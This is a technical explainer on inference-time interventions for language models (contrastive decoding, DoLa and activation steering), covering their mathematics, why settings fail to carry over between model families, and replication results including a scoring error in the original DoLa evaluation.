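# Why inference-time interventions work on some language model families and not on others

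## The interventions, and three meanings of "transfer"

Inference-time interventions change what a language model writes while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Some alter the scores the model gives to possible next words, and others alter the intermediate values used to compute those scores. They take little computation compared with retraining, and safety researchers have tried using them to make models more truthful or more likely to refuse harmful requests. Results vary widely between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied one such method, DoLa, to ten models. It raised the truthfulness score of Meta's Llama 7B from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered that of Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39.

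The score is MC1 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several answer choices, one of them correct, and MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. "7B" and "72B" are sizes in billions of weights. Llama and Qwen are also separate model families. A family is the set of models from one developer that share an architecture and most of a training recipe. Two models are too few to tell whether size, architecture or training explains this reversal.

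### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling every logit doubles those differences, so the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, in the same order but with more weight on the top token. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text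 and repeats the computation.

The model computes the logits using a stack of layers (32 in Llama 7B). At each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2-XL, thousands in larger models). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and its values activations. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into logits.

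Both kinds of intervention use this design. Because every layer writes into the same vector, a researcher can apply the final step after layer 10, for example, and read the logits as if the model had stopped there. A researcher can also add a vector to the stream halfway through the model, and it becomes part of the input to every later layer.

Developers build these models in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a request. All later training is called post-training. An instruction-tuned model, such as Llama 2 Chat, has had further training on requests and good responses, often with reinforcement learning (training by reward) from human judgements. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. Some models learn such behaviour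 through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ considerably inside.

### Contrastive decoding and DoLa

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that the typical faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small ones. They ran a large model, the expert, alongside a small one, the amateur, and chose tokens by the difference between the two log-probabilities. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the method in terms of logits and gave it an adjustable strength α:

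z = (1 + α)·z_expert − α·z_amateur

When α = 0, the expert's probabilities are unchanged. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies p_expert(w) by (p_expert(w) / p_amateur(w))^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the expert gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B 0.4, while the amateur gives A 0.6 and B 0.1. At α = 0.5, the weights before rescaling are about 0.46 for A and 0.80 for B, so B overtakes A. As α grows without limit, the choice depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, as in the 2022 version.

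The ratio alone is a bad guide. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", a nonsensical continuation in its context, with a probability of 3×10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8×10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Both numbers are negligible, yet their ratio is enormous and the token wins. The opposite error also occurs. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the contrast is almost zero and the obviously right token scores badly. The remedy is a plausibility constraint, which discards any token far less likely than the expert's top choice:

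keep token w only if p_expert(w) ≥ β · max p_expert

Both papers set the cut-off β to 0.1 as their standard value (O'Brien and Lewis swap the letters α and β). When the expert gives one token a very high probability, only that token survives and the amateur has no influence. The effect of the cut-off depends on the strength α. At α = 0.5, "NetMessage" would have a weight of about 6×10⁻⁷ and would not be chosen even without the cut-off. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the cut-off made little difference at strengths below 1.

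DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, needs no second model. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used an earlier layer of the same model as the amateur. At each token, the method converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities after the final layer (q_N) and after each layer j in a set of candidates (q_j). It then measures how far each q_j lies from q_N by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

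JSD(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖R) + ½·KL(Q‖R), where R is the average of P and Q and KL(P‖R) = Σ_w P(w)·log(P(w)/R(w))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. The candidate layer M with the largest divergence becomes the amateur for that token. Each vocabulary token w whose probability q_N(w) is at least β times the largest value of q_N gets the score log q_N(w) − log q_M(w), and the method excludes the rest. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

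This method assumes that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about level through the layers, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises towards the final layers, so subtracting an early layer favours "Olympia". In LLaMA-7B, they found that predictions of names and dates were often still changing in the last few layers, whereas predictions of words like "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. This pattern may not hold in other models, and if the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rise together at the same layer, the subtraction does little to favour the correct one.

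DoLa also requires choosing a block of candidate layers. On LLaMA-7B, the upper half of the layers worked best on validation data for TruthfulQA, while the lower half worked best for FACTOR, a test in which the model has to identify the true continuation of a passage. The best setting can therefore change with the task, even within one model.

### Activation steering

Steering edits the residual stream rather than the token scores. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They multiplied this difference, the steering vector, by a coefficient and added it to the stream while the model processed a new prompt. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions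 mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts brings a lot of accidental detail with it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead. Each pair consists of one two-option question, which ends once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (c⁺) and once with the other letter (c⁻). Where a_L is the activation at layer L on that final letter, the steering vector over n questions p_i is

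v = (1/n) · Σ_i [ a_L(p_i, c_i⁺) − a_L(p_i, c_i⁻) ]

The wording of each question largely cancels in the subtraction. The difference between the letters "A" and "B" cancels in the average, provided that the behaviour sits behind each letter about equally often. To steer, the program replaces h, the activation at layer L, with h + α·v at every position after the user's prompt. A positive α encourages the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. (This α is a strength too, but on a different scale from the one in contrastive decoding.)

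In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer, which accepts correction or modification by developers, was 0.45 at steering strength α = −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at α = +1. Steerability is the change in such a score per unit of strength. Here the score rose by 0.38 over two units, so steerability was 0.19. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the three values were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly reduced the behaviour it should have increased.

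The same α can have different effects in different models, because the length of the residual-stream vector differs between layers and between families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives up a fixed strength for this reason, since it would be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. A better measure is the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation that receives it. A vector of length 10 is a dose of 0.1 where the activation has length 100, and 0.5 where it has length 20. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses nearly the same ratio, but divides by the typical length at that layer.

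### Calibration

Contrastive decoding depends on the size of the logits as well as their order, so it matters whether a model's probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the answers:

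ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This number doesn't show the direction of the errors, although the model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. It also doesn't measure knowledge, since a model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident has an ECE of zero.

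*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. Its simplest remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. Like the doubling in the three-token example, this changes confidence but not the order of the tokens, so accuracy does not change.

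### What the first papers tested

The founding papers established that each method can work. They had little to offer on how widely.

| Paper | Method | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Contrastive decoding | GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B as experts |
| O'Brien and Lewis | Contrastive decoding with adjustable strength | LLaMA 1 at four sizes; one check on FLAN-T5 |
| Chuang and colleagues | DoLa | LLaMA 1 at four sizes; checks on MPT-7B and GPT-2 Medium |
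| Turner and colleagues | Steering from one prompt pair | GPT-2-XL at first; later also OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-3-8B |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Contrastive activation addition | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B |

Four of the five use a Llama model somewhere, and two rely almost entirely on the first Llama generation. Ablations and appendices showed signs of trouble with transfer from the start. For example, Li and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.1 throughout but used a different amateur temperature for each family, 1.0 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2.

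O'Brien and Lewis raised LLaMA-65B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 51.0% to 57.7% with α = 0.25. At α = 1, the same model fell to 44.6%, below its starting score, while the 30B model still improved from 35.2% to 42.0%. An amateur model with 1.5 billion parameters helped, but one with 7 billion hurt performance. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about two points. They also tested FLAN-T5, which is outside the Llama family, and it gained at most one point on GSM8K.

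DoLa's record was similar. Chuang and colleagues reported large gains on most TruthfulQA measures at all four LLaMA sizes, though MC1 for the 33B model fell from 31.7% to 30.5%. MPT-7B mostly improved too, but GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million weights, did not. Its accuracy on the news part of FACTOR dropped from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chuang and colleagues conjectured that such a small model has too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ usefully. That may be right, but GPT-2 Medium also belongs to a different family from LLaMA, so this one model can't show whether size or family explains the result.

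The steering papers offer fewer comparisons between model families. Turner and colleagues found that steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT-6.7B, but only from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3-8B, which was less toxic to begin with. Panickssery and colleagues tested only one family.

### Recipe, setting and vector transfer

When researchers write that an intervention "transfers" to another model, they may mean that the method, its settings, or a particular vector also works on that model. Each of these claims needs its own test.

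Recipe transfer means that the same method, refitted on another model, has the same kind of effect there. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense in instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the directions separately for each model and searched for the best layer and strength in each. When the models wrote free sentences, 94% of Llama's outputs and 96% of Qwen's were intact sentences in the target tense, so the recipe transferred. But DoLa's recipe did not transfer to Qwen 2 72B. Da Silva and colleagues tuned the layer range and cut-off for each model, and the score still fell.

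Setting transfer means that the same layer, strength and thresholds work on another model without retuning. Settings did not transfer in the tense experiment. With vectors of length 1, Llama needed strengths of 5 to 25 and Qwen needed 100 to 250, so a strength of 20 taken from Llama would have been at least five times too weak for Qwen. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's longer activations. A dose set relative to activation length would correct for that difference.

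Layer numbers cause the same difficulty. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tried to push answers about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 13 had no effect in Gemma-2-2B but worked cleanly in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Layer 13 is halfway through the Gemma model but about four fifths of the way through the smaller OLMo model. The layer that did work in Gemma, layer 22, is at nearly the same relative depth as layer 13 in OLMo, so for this pair the relative depth would have carried over even though the layer number did not. Settings can also carry over between model sizes within a family. Layer 13 was the best place to steer Llama 2 7B Chat, and it still moved most behaviours in the 13B version, whose own best layer was usually 14 or 15.

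Vector transfer means that a steering vector computed from one model works when inserted into another. In an early case, Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model also steered the chat model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. Those two models have the same dimensions, and the chat model was fine-tuned from the base model. Copying a vector directly between unrelated models is meaningless because, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains, their activation vectors have different numbers of entries and their axes do not correspond. A researcher first has to run the same neutral text through both models, fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other, and pass the steering vector through that map.

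Sadeghi and Becker did this among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for truthfulness and sentiment. They also mapped probes, which are directions that detect a concept without changing it. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance in the new model. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes kept of their performance, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

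Within a family, the results are better but uneven. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 steered the 8B version in most cases after mapping. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion weights, and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. However, the steering strength had to be tuned again for each model.

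*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports two language-steering tasks where the recipe worked on Gemma-2-2B but vectors mapped from Gemma-2-9B failed. Accuracy with the smaller model's own vectors was 0.31 on the Bulgarian task and 0.42 on the Czech task, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 with the mapped vectors. Transfer tended to go better for languages that are more common in web text.

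A failure of one kind of transfer therefore does not imply a failure of the others. An engineer who copies a layer and a strength from a Llama model to a Qwen model and sees no change has learned only that those settings do not suit Qwen. To test whether the recipe works there, the engineer must refit the vector and search again for the layer and strength.

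## What the mathematics predicts when settings are carried over

The effect of a cut-off of 0.1 depends on how widely the expert's logits spread, and the effect of a steering strength of 20 depends on how long the activation vectors are. Both quantities differ greatly between models, so the same settings can have different effects when carried over from one model to another.

### When a confident expert cancels the contrast

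The plausibility constraint keeps token w only if p(w) ≥ β · p_max. Taking logarithms turns this into a rule about logits, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits:

z_max − z_w ≤ ln(1/β)

For β = 0.1, the largest permitted gap is ln 10, or about 2.30, whichever model serves as the expert.

Suppose an expert gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gap from A to B is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 and from A to C it is 0.92, so all three tokens remain candidates. A second expert ranks the tokens in the same order, but its logits are five times as large. Its gaps are 2.55 and 4.58, its probabilities are about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and only A remains. Li and colleagues give every discarded token a score of minus infinity, so the contrast cannot change the choice of A, whatever the amateur or the value of α.

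If the expert's top probability exceeds 1/(1 + β), which is about 0.91 for β = 0.1, all the other tokens together have less than β times that probability, so the cut-off removes them all. An engineer can run the expert alone and count the steps where its top probability is above 0.91. At those steps, contrastive decoding with this cut-off has no effect on the choice of token, whichever amateur is used. The same holds for DoLa, which applies the cut-off to the final layer's probabilities.

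In the example, lowering the cut-off to 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, would readmit B and C. But the strength would need attention too. If the expert's logits grow by a factor c and the amateur's do not, the combined score becomes

(1 + α)·c·z_expert − α·z_amateur = c · [(1 + α)·z_expert − (α/c)·z_amateur]

The amateur now has 1/c of its former weight relative to the expert. Suppose the amateur gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With the first expert, B overtakes A once α passes 0.40. With the sharper expert, B never overtakes A, even without a cut-off, because the ratio of expert to amateur probability is already higher for A (1.53) than for B (0.72). If the amateur's logits are also five times as large, the threshold returns to 0.40 and only the cut-off prevents B from being chosen.

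These predictions depend on a model's confidence, not its calibration. A model that gives its answers a probability of 0.92 and is right 92% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the contrast has as little room to change its output as it would if the model were right less often. Real models also differ by more than one common factor, and how overconfident post-training makes them has to be measured.

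When a model writes freely and with high confidence, the contrast cannot change which tokens it chooses, so the prediction is no effect rather than harm. The exception is tests that score ready-made answers, such as MC1, where a correct answer containing even one discarded token scores minus infinity unless the tester softens the rule for discarding tokens.

### Contrastive decoding as extrapolation

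Where several tokens do survive, the meaning of α depends on the pair of models. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, proved that the method can be equivalent to using a larger model that nobody has trained. The proof assumes that each token's logit follows a straight line as the logarithm of model size s increases:

z_w(s) = a_w + b_w · ln s

A token with a positive slope b_w gains as models grow, and one with a negative slope loses. Putting the expert's size s_E and the amateur's size s_A into the contrastive formula gives

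(1 + α)·z_w(s_E) − α·z_w(s_A) = a_w + b_w · [ln s_E + α·ln(s_E/s_A)]

The right-hand side is the same line, read at a larger size:

s_H = s_E · (s_E/s_A)^α

O'Brien and Lewis's results on school math problems can be interpreted this way. Their expert had 65 billion weights and their amateur 1.5 billion. With this pair, α = 0.25 corresponds to a model of about 170 billion weights, and the score rose, while α = 1 corresponds to about 2.8 trillion, and the score fell. With the 30B expert, α = 1 corresponds to only 600 billion weights, and the score rose. A linear trend that holds up to some model size and then fails would produce this pattern, but three results on one benchmark are weak evidence for it.

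The formula also shows why α does not carry over between pairs. Chang and colleagues paired Pythia 6.9B with an amateur of 70 million weights, OPT-6.7B with one of 125 million, and Qwen1.5 4B with one of 0.5 billion. At α = 0.5, the formula extrapolates to a model 9.9 times the expert's size for Pythia, 7.3 times for OPT and 2.8 times for Qwen. Extrapolating to ten times the expert's size would require an α of 0.50 for Pythia, 0.58 for OPT and 1.11 for Qwen.

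This correction depends on the assumption that the expert and amateur lie on one scaling curve. They should have had the same data and similar training, so that they differ mainly in size. If their data differ, the formula exaggerates that difference instead. In Chang and colleagues' example, an amateur that favours "Biden" over "Trump" more than the expert does would push the output towards "Trump", even in a sentence about who was president after 2020. The same reasoning applies to other contrasts, such as a model with and without a document in its prompt.

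Linear extrapolation from the amateur to the expert can also fail within one family. Chang and colleagues call one such failure "obvious blindness". In their illustration, the clues in a question point to "Bees". Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the expert also gives appreciable probability to the rarer and less accurate "Invertebrates". As an invented example, suppose the amateur's logits are 6 for "Bees" and 0 for "Invertebrates", and the expert's are 7 and 5. At α = 1 the scores are 8 and 10, so the worse answer ranks first. The cut-off does not prevent this, because the expert's gap of 2 is within the permitted 2.30.

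Their question-answering tests fit this account. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. On QASC, a set of science questions, contrastive decoding lowered Pythia 6.9B's perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74. When the prompt also contained the relevant facts, which makes the questions easier, perplexity fell only from 5.70 to 5.69. The real Pythia 12B reached 4.78 with those facts, although on a slightly different selection of questions. Scaling up therefore seems to have brought an improvement that the extrapolation did not reproduce.

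The assumption also seems to fit some families better than others. Contrastive decoding made Pythia's free text more factual but helped OPT much less, and Chang and colleagues concluded that the straight line is a poorer fit for OPT. Their replacement fits a curve through models of several sizes, and its advantage over contrastive decoding was larger on OPT than on Pythia. But one of its training settings needed a separate value for each family, from 0.4 for OPT to 1.0 for Qwen, because the families' logits cover different ranges. Chang and colleagues were unsure whether their curves would still fit after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their theorem also does not cover plain subtraction, which DoLa uses and which corresponds to an infinite α.

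### Relative dose and the angle of the turn

In steering, the equivalent problem is the length of the activation. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The activation then turns by an angle θ whose tangent is the relative dose:

tan θ = ‖added vector‖ / ‖activation‖

Adding a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 20 is a dose of 0.5 and turns the activation by about 27 degrees. Adding the same vector to an activation of length 200 is a dose of 0.05 and turns it by only about 3 degrees.

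Differences between real models can be larger than that. Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured average activation lengths at the steering layer of four instruction-tuned models in *Steering Under Compression*. The last two columns are calculated from their measurements.

| Model | Activation length | Dose from a vector of length 10 | Turn if perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 1.06 | 47° |
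| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 0.96 | 44° |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 0.037 | 2.1° |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 0.025 | 1.4° |

The range of strengths that Bhandari and Wade had to search grew with these lengths. The range for Gemma was so wide that they left Gemma out of their sentiment experiment. Lengths may vary less among successive models from one developer. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found similar lengths at the first layer in three generations of OLMo, and attributes the similarity to their inherited training recipe.

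The mismatch is worst when researchers scale vectors to length 1, as Klerings and colleagues did. Keeping vectors at their natural length partly corrects for it, because models with long activations tend to produce long vectors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) extracted function vectors, which represent a task shown through examples, with average lengths of 277–283 in Gemma and 9.7–12.6 in Mistral.

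The angle matters because of normalisation layers. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) describes as a projection onto a sphere, apart from learned weights g. With the radius √d that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives for a stream of d numbers, the formula is

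RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i · √d · h_i / ‖h‖

Multiplying h by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 10, so the output stays the same. The next layer's input therefore depends on the activation's direction but not its length.

Length still has an indirect effect. Each layer adds its output to the original stream, before any rescaling, and an addition of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the effects of direction and length in seven models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simple classifier distinguished truthful from untruthful answers with 81.6% accuracy from the full activations, 81.1% from activations scaled to length 1, and 53.8% from length alone, so the concept lay almost entirely in the direction. Under strong steering at a fixed angle, however,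 making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered tasks stayed within about 2.5 points. Since rescaling removes the extra length from the next layer's input, the benefit must come from the way later layers' additions combine with the stream.

### Too little and too much

Normalisation also determines what happens at very high strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α grows without limit, a transformer's logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector. Each layer reads a normalised input, so the amount it can add stays bounded while α·v keeps growing. Eventually α·v dominates the stream, and the model's next-token probabilities approach the same values for every prompt. The α at which this happens depends on the length of the activations,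 so a strength that is moderate for Qwen could be destructive for Llama.

For strengths in between, they analysed a simplified model without normalisation, in which each logit changes in proportion to α. Let m_w be the average log-probability of token w after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that do not. The logit of w then changes by α·m_w, up to a constant shared by all tokens, and the softmax formula gives

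d ln p(w) / dα = m_w − Σ_u p(u)·m_u

As the steering strength α increases, a token gains probability while its m_w is above the current average. Steering keeps raising that average because it moves probability towards tokens with high m_w. The probability of most tokens therefore rises, peaks and falls, and only tokens with the highest m_w keep gaining. Tokens that belong to the concept peak later than the others, which leaves a useful range of strengths before the output collapses onto a few words. The peak depends on the prompt, so even within one model no single α is best for every prompt.

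The theory also predicts that, near α = 0, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows as ½·α²·V, where V is the average variance of m over the tokens the model might produce. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the added error, and the same strength adds more error where V is larger. The simplified model assumes perfect training and treats each concept as a separate set of words, which real concepts are not. Still, Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed both the rise and fall of token probabilities and the U-shaped error curve around α = 0 in eleven real language models.

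### Strength as a fraction of activation length

The natural remedy is to tie the strength to the activation's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales the concept direction to length 1, written d̂, and steers with

h′ = h + c·‖h‖·d̂

The dose is then exactly c in every model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this separately for each token, which matters more in some families than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths at the last token of a prompt varied by about 53% of their average in Gemma-2-9B, but by 7–8% in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A fixed vector therefore gives an uneven dose even within Gemma-2-9B.

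Equal doses still do not guarantee equal turns, because activations may already point partly towards the concept or away from it. If c₀ is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept direction before steering, and γ is the cosine wanted afterwards, Aparin and Gaintseva show that the added vector needs a length of

‖h‖ · [γ·√(1 − c₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − c₀]

Reaching γ = 0.5 takes a dose of 0.58 from a perpendicular start (c₀ = 0), 0.25 from c₀ = 0.3, and 0.85 from c₀ = −0.3. A model whose activations already point partly towards the concept can therefore need less than a third of the dose required when they point partly away from it.

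A relative dose of 1 can be much larger than the natural differences between examples. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model whose activations had average lengths of 244 to 391 at the chosen layers, while the differences between its emotional and neutral examples had lengths of 33 to 59. A dose of 1 would have been about seven times as large as those differences. A dose of 0.14 would avoid this, so relative dose can still be used as a unit, but 1 should not be treated as a normal strength.

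### What rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling the settings for each model removes mismatches that come only from differences in scale. This is done by matching the cut-off to the spread of the logits, α to the ratio of model sizes, and the steering strength to the norm of the activations. Rescaling does not determine which layer to use, and it cannot help when the model lacks the signal the intervention needs.

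Contrastive decoding has no signal when the amateur's logits differ from the expert's by the same amount for every token. The subtraction then shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for any value of α. Steering has no signal when the vector does not point in a direction that later layers use for the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested this by comparing fitted vectors with random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and strengths in four models. The fitted vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, and the random ones by 0.001.

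A failed transfer can look the same in either case. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the intervention needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in Qwen and 1 in Llama. The paper reports that Gemma-2-9B resisted the intervention even though the relevant directions were arranged much as in the smaller Gemma. Gemma-2-9B also has the longest activations in the table above, so if it received the same raw strength as the smaller model, the dose may have been too small.

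Differences may remain after rescaling. *Same recipe, different curves*, by bamdad, reports a small test of steering towards formal language. The effect in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at a relative dose of about 0.05 and then reversed, while in Llama-3.1-8B it kept rising until the text broke down just above 0.2. The test used only one vector for each model and concept and measured formality with a crude count based on vocabulary, so it shows at most that such differences can occur.

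The formality vector for Mistral-7B had almost no effect at any dose, but the vector was noise. When bamdad refitted it on different subsets of the examples, the resulting directions disagreed and were sometimes nearly opposite. The lack of effect is therefore not evidence about Mistral. Refitting a vector on subsets is an easy check to make before concluding that a model cannot be steered.

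## Replications on many models

Researchers need to test an intervention on many models, searching for new settings on each, to tell whether it fails because of its settings or because of the method itself. Da Silva and colleagues did this for DoLa on ten models and for function vectors and task vectors, two methods that edit activations, on up to 36. The 36 models belong to 14 families from eight developers and have between 1.5 billion and about 70 billion weights.

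### DoLa on ten models

For each model, Da Silva and colleagues first tried four blocks of candidate layers with the cut-off β at 0.1, the value in the original paper. They then tried five other cut-offs, from 0 to 0.9, on the best block. They tested on TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. For TruthfulQA they report MC1 and MC2. MC2 uses questions with several true and several false answers and measures the share of probability the model gives to the true ones. The table gives each model's score without DoLa and with the best DoLa setting.

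| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | over 15 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85 → 86 |
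| Mistral v0.1 7B | unknown | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.75 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | over 7 | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | over 7 | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Llama 7B, from the family that DoLa's reputation is based on, is the only model with a clear gain on all three scores. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR. Mistral, OLMo and Llama 3 8B barely changed, and both Qwen 2 models got worse on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so an MC1 score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A change of one point means little, but Llama 7B's gain of six and Qwen 2 72B's loss of five are harder to attribute to chance. Da Silva and colleagues also used the test scores themselves to pick the best of nine settings, which favours DoLa and so makes the failures more convincing than the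 successes.

Some of the baselines are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives Qwen 2 7B a baseline MC1 of 0.355 instead of 0.39, which would turn its loss into a gain. But that baseline matches one of the model's DoLa results to four decimal places on all three TruthfulQA measures, so it is probably a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, the error may be in the main table, where the baseline equals the DoLa score, while in the appendix MC1 falls from 0.368 to 0.354. DoLa did not help that model in either version.

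No single setting was best for all ten models. A cut-off of 0, which lets every token through, gave the best MC1 in seven of them, while Qwen 2 72B did best at 0.5. Settings also did not carry over between benchmarks. Pythia scored best on TruthfulQA at a cut-off of 0, but on FACTOR, with a different block of layers, the same cut-off lowered its score from 51% to 28%, barely better than guessing.

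### The scoring error

Da Silva and colleagues also found a mistake in how the original paper scored multiple-choice answers. An answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token cannot raise the total. But DoLa's raw score for a token, log q_N − log q_M, is positive whenever the final layer gives the token more probability than the early layer does. Chuang and colleagues added up these raw scores without applying the final softmax, so longer answers could score higher just because they had more tokens.

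Suppose a false answer has three tokens and a true one has eight, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The totals are −3 and −8, and the false answer wins. If every token instead has a raw score of +2, the totals are 6 and 16, and the true answer wins because of its length. The softmax removes this bias. At each step it subtracts the same quantity from every raw score s:

log p(w) = s_w − log Σ_u exp(s_u)

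The results are log-probabilities again, and none of them is above zero.

To show that the length bias was enough to produce the reported gains, Da Silva and colleagues left out the early layer. They shifted Llama 7B's final logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and added up the results without a softmax. This procedure uses no information about truth beyond what the model's ordinary logits contain. It raised MC1 from 0.257 to 0.318 and MC2 from 0.41 to 0.62, compared with 0.316 and 0.62 for DoLa with the faulty scoring.

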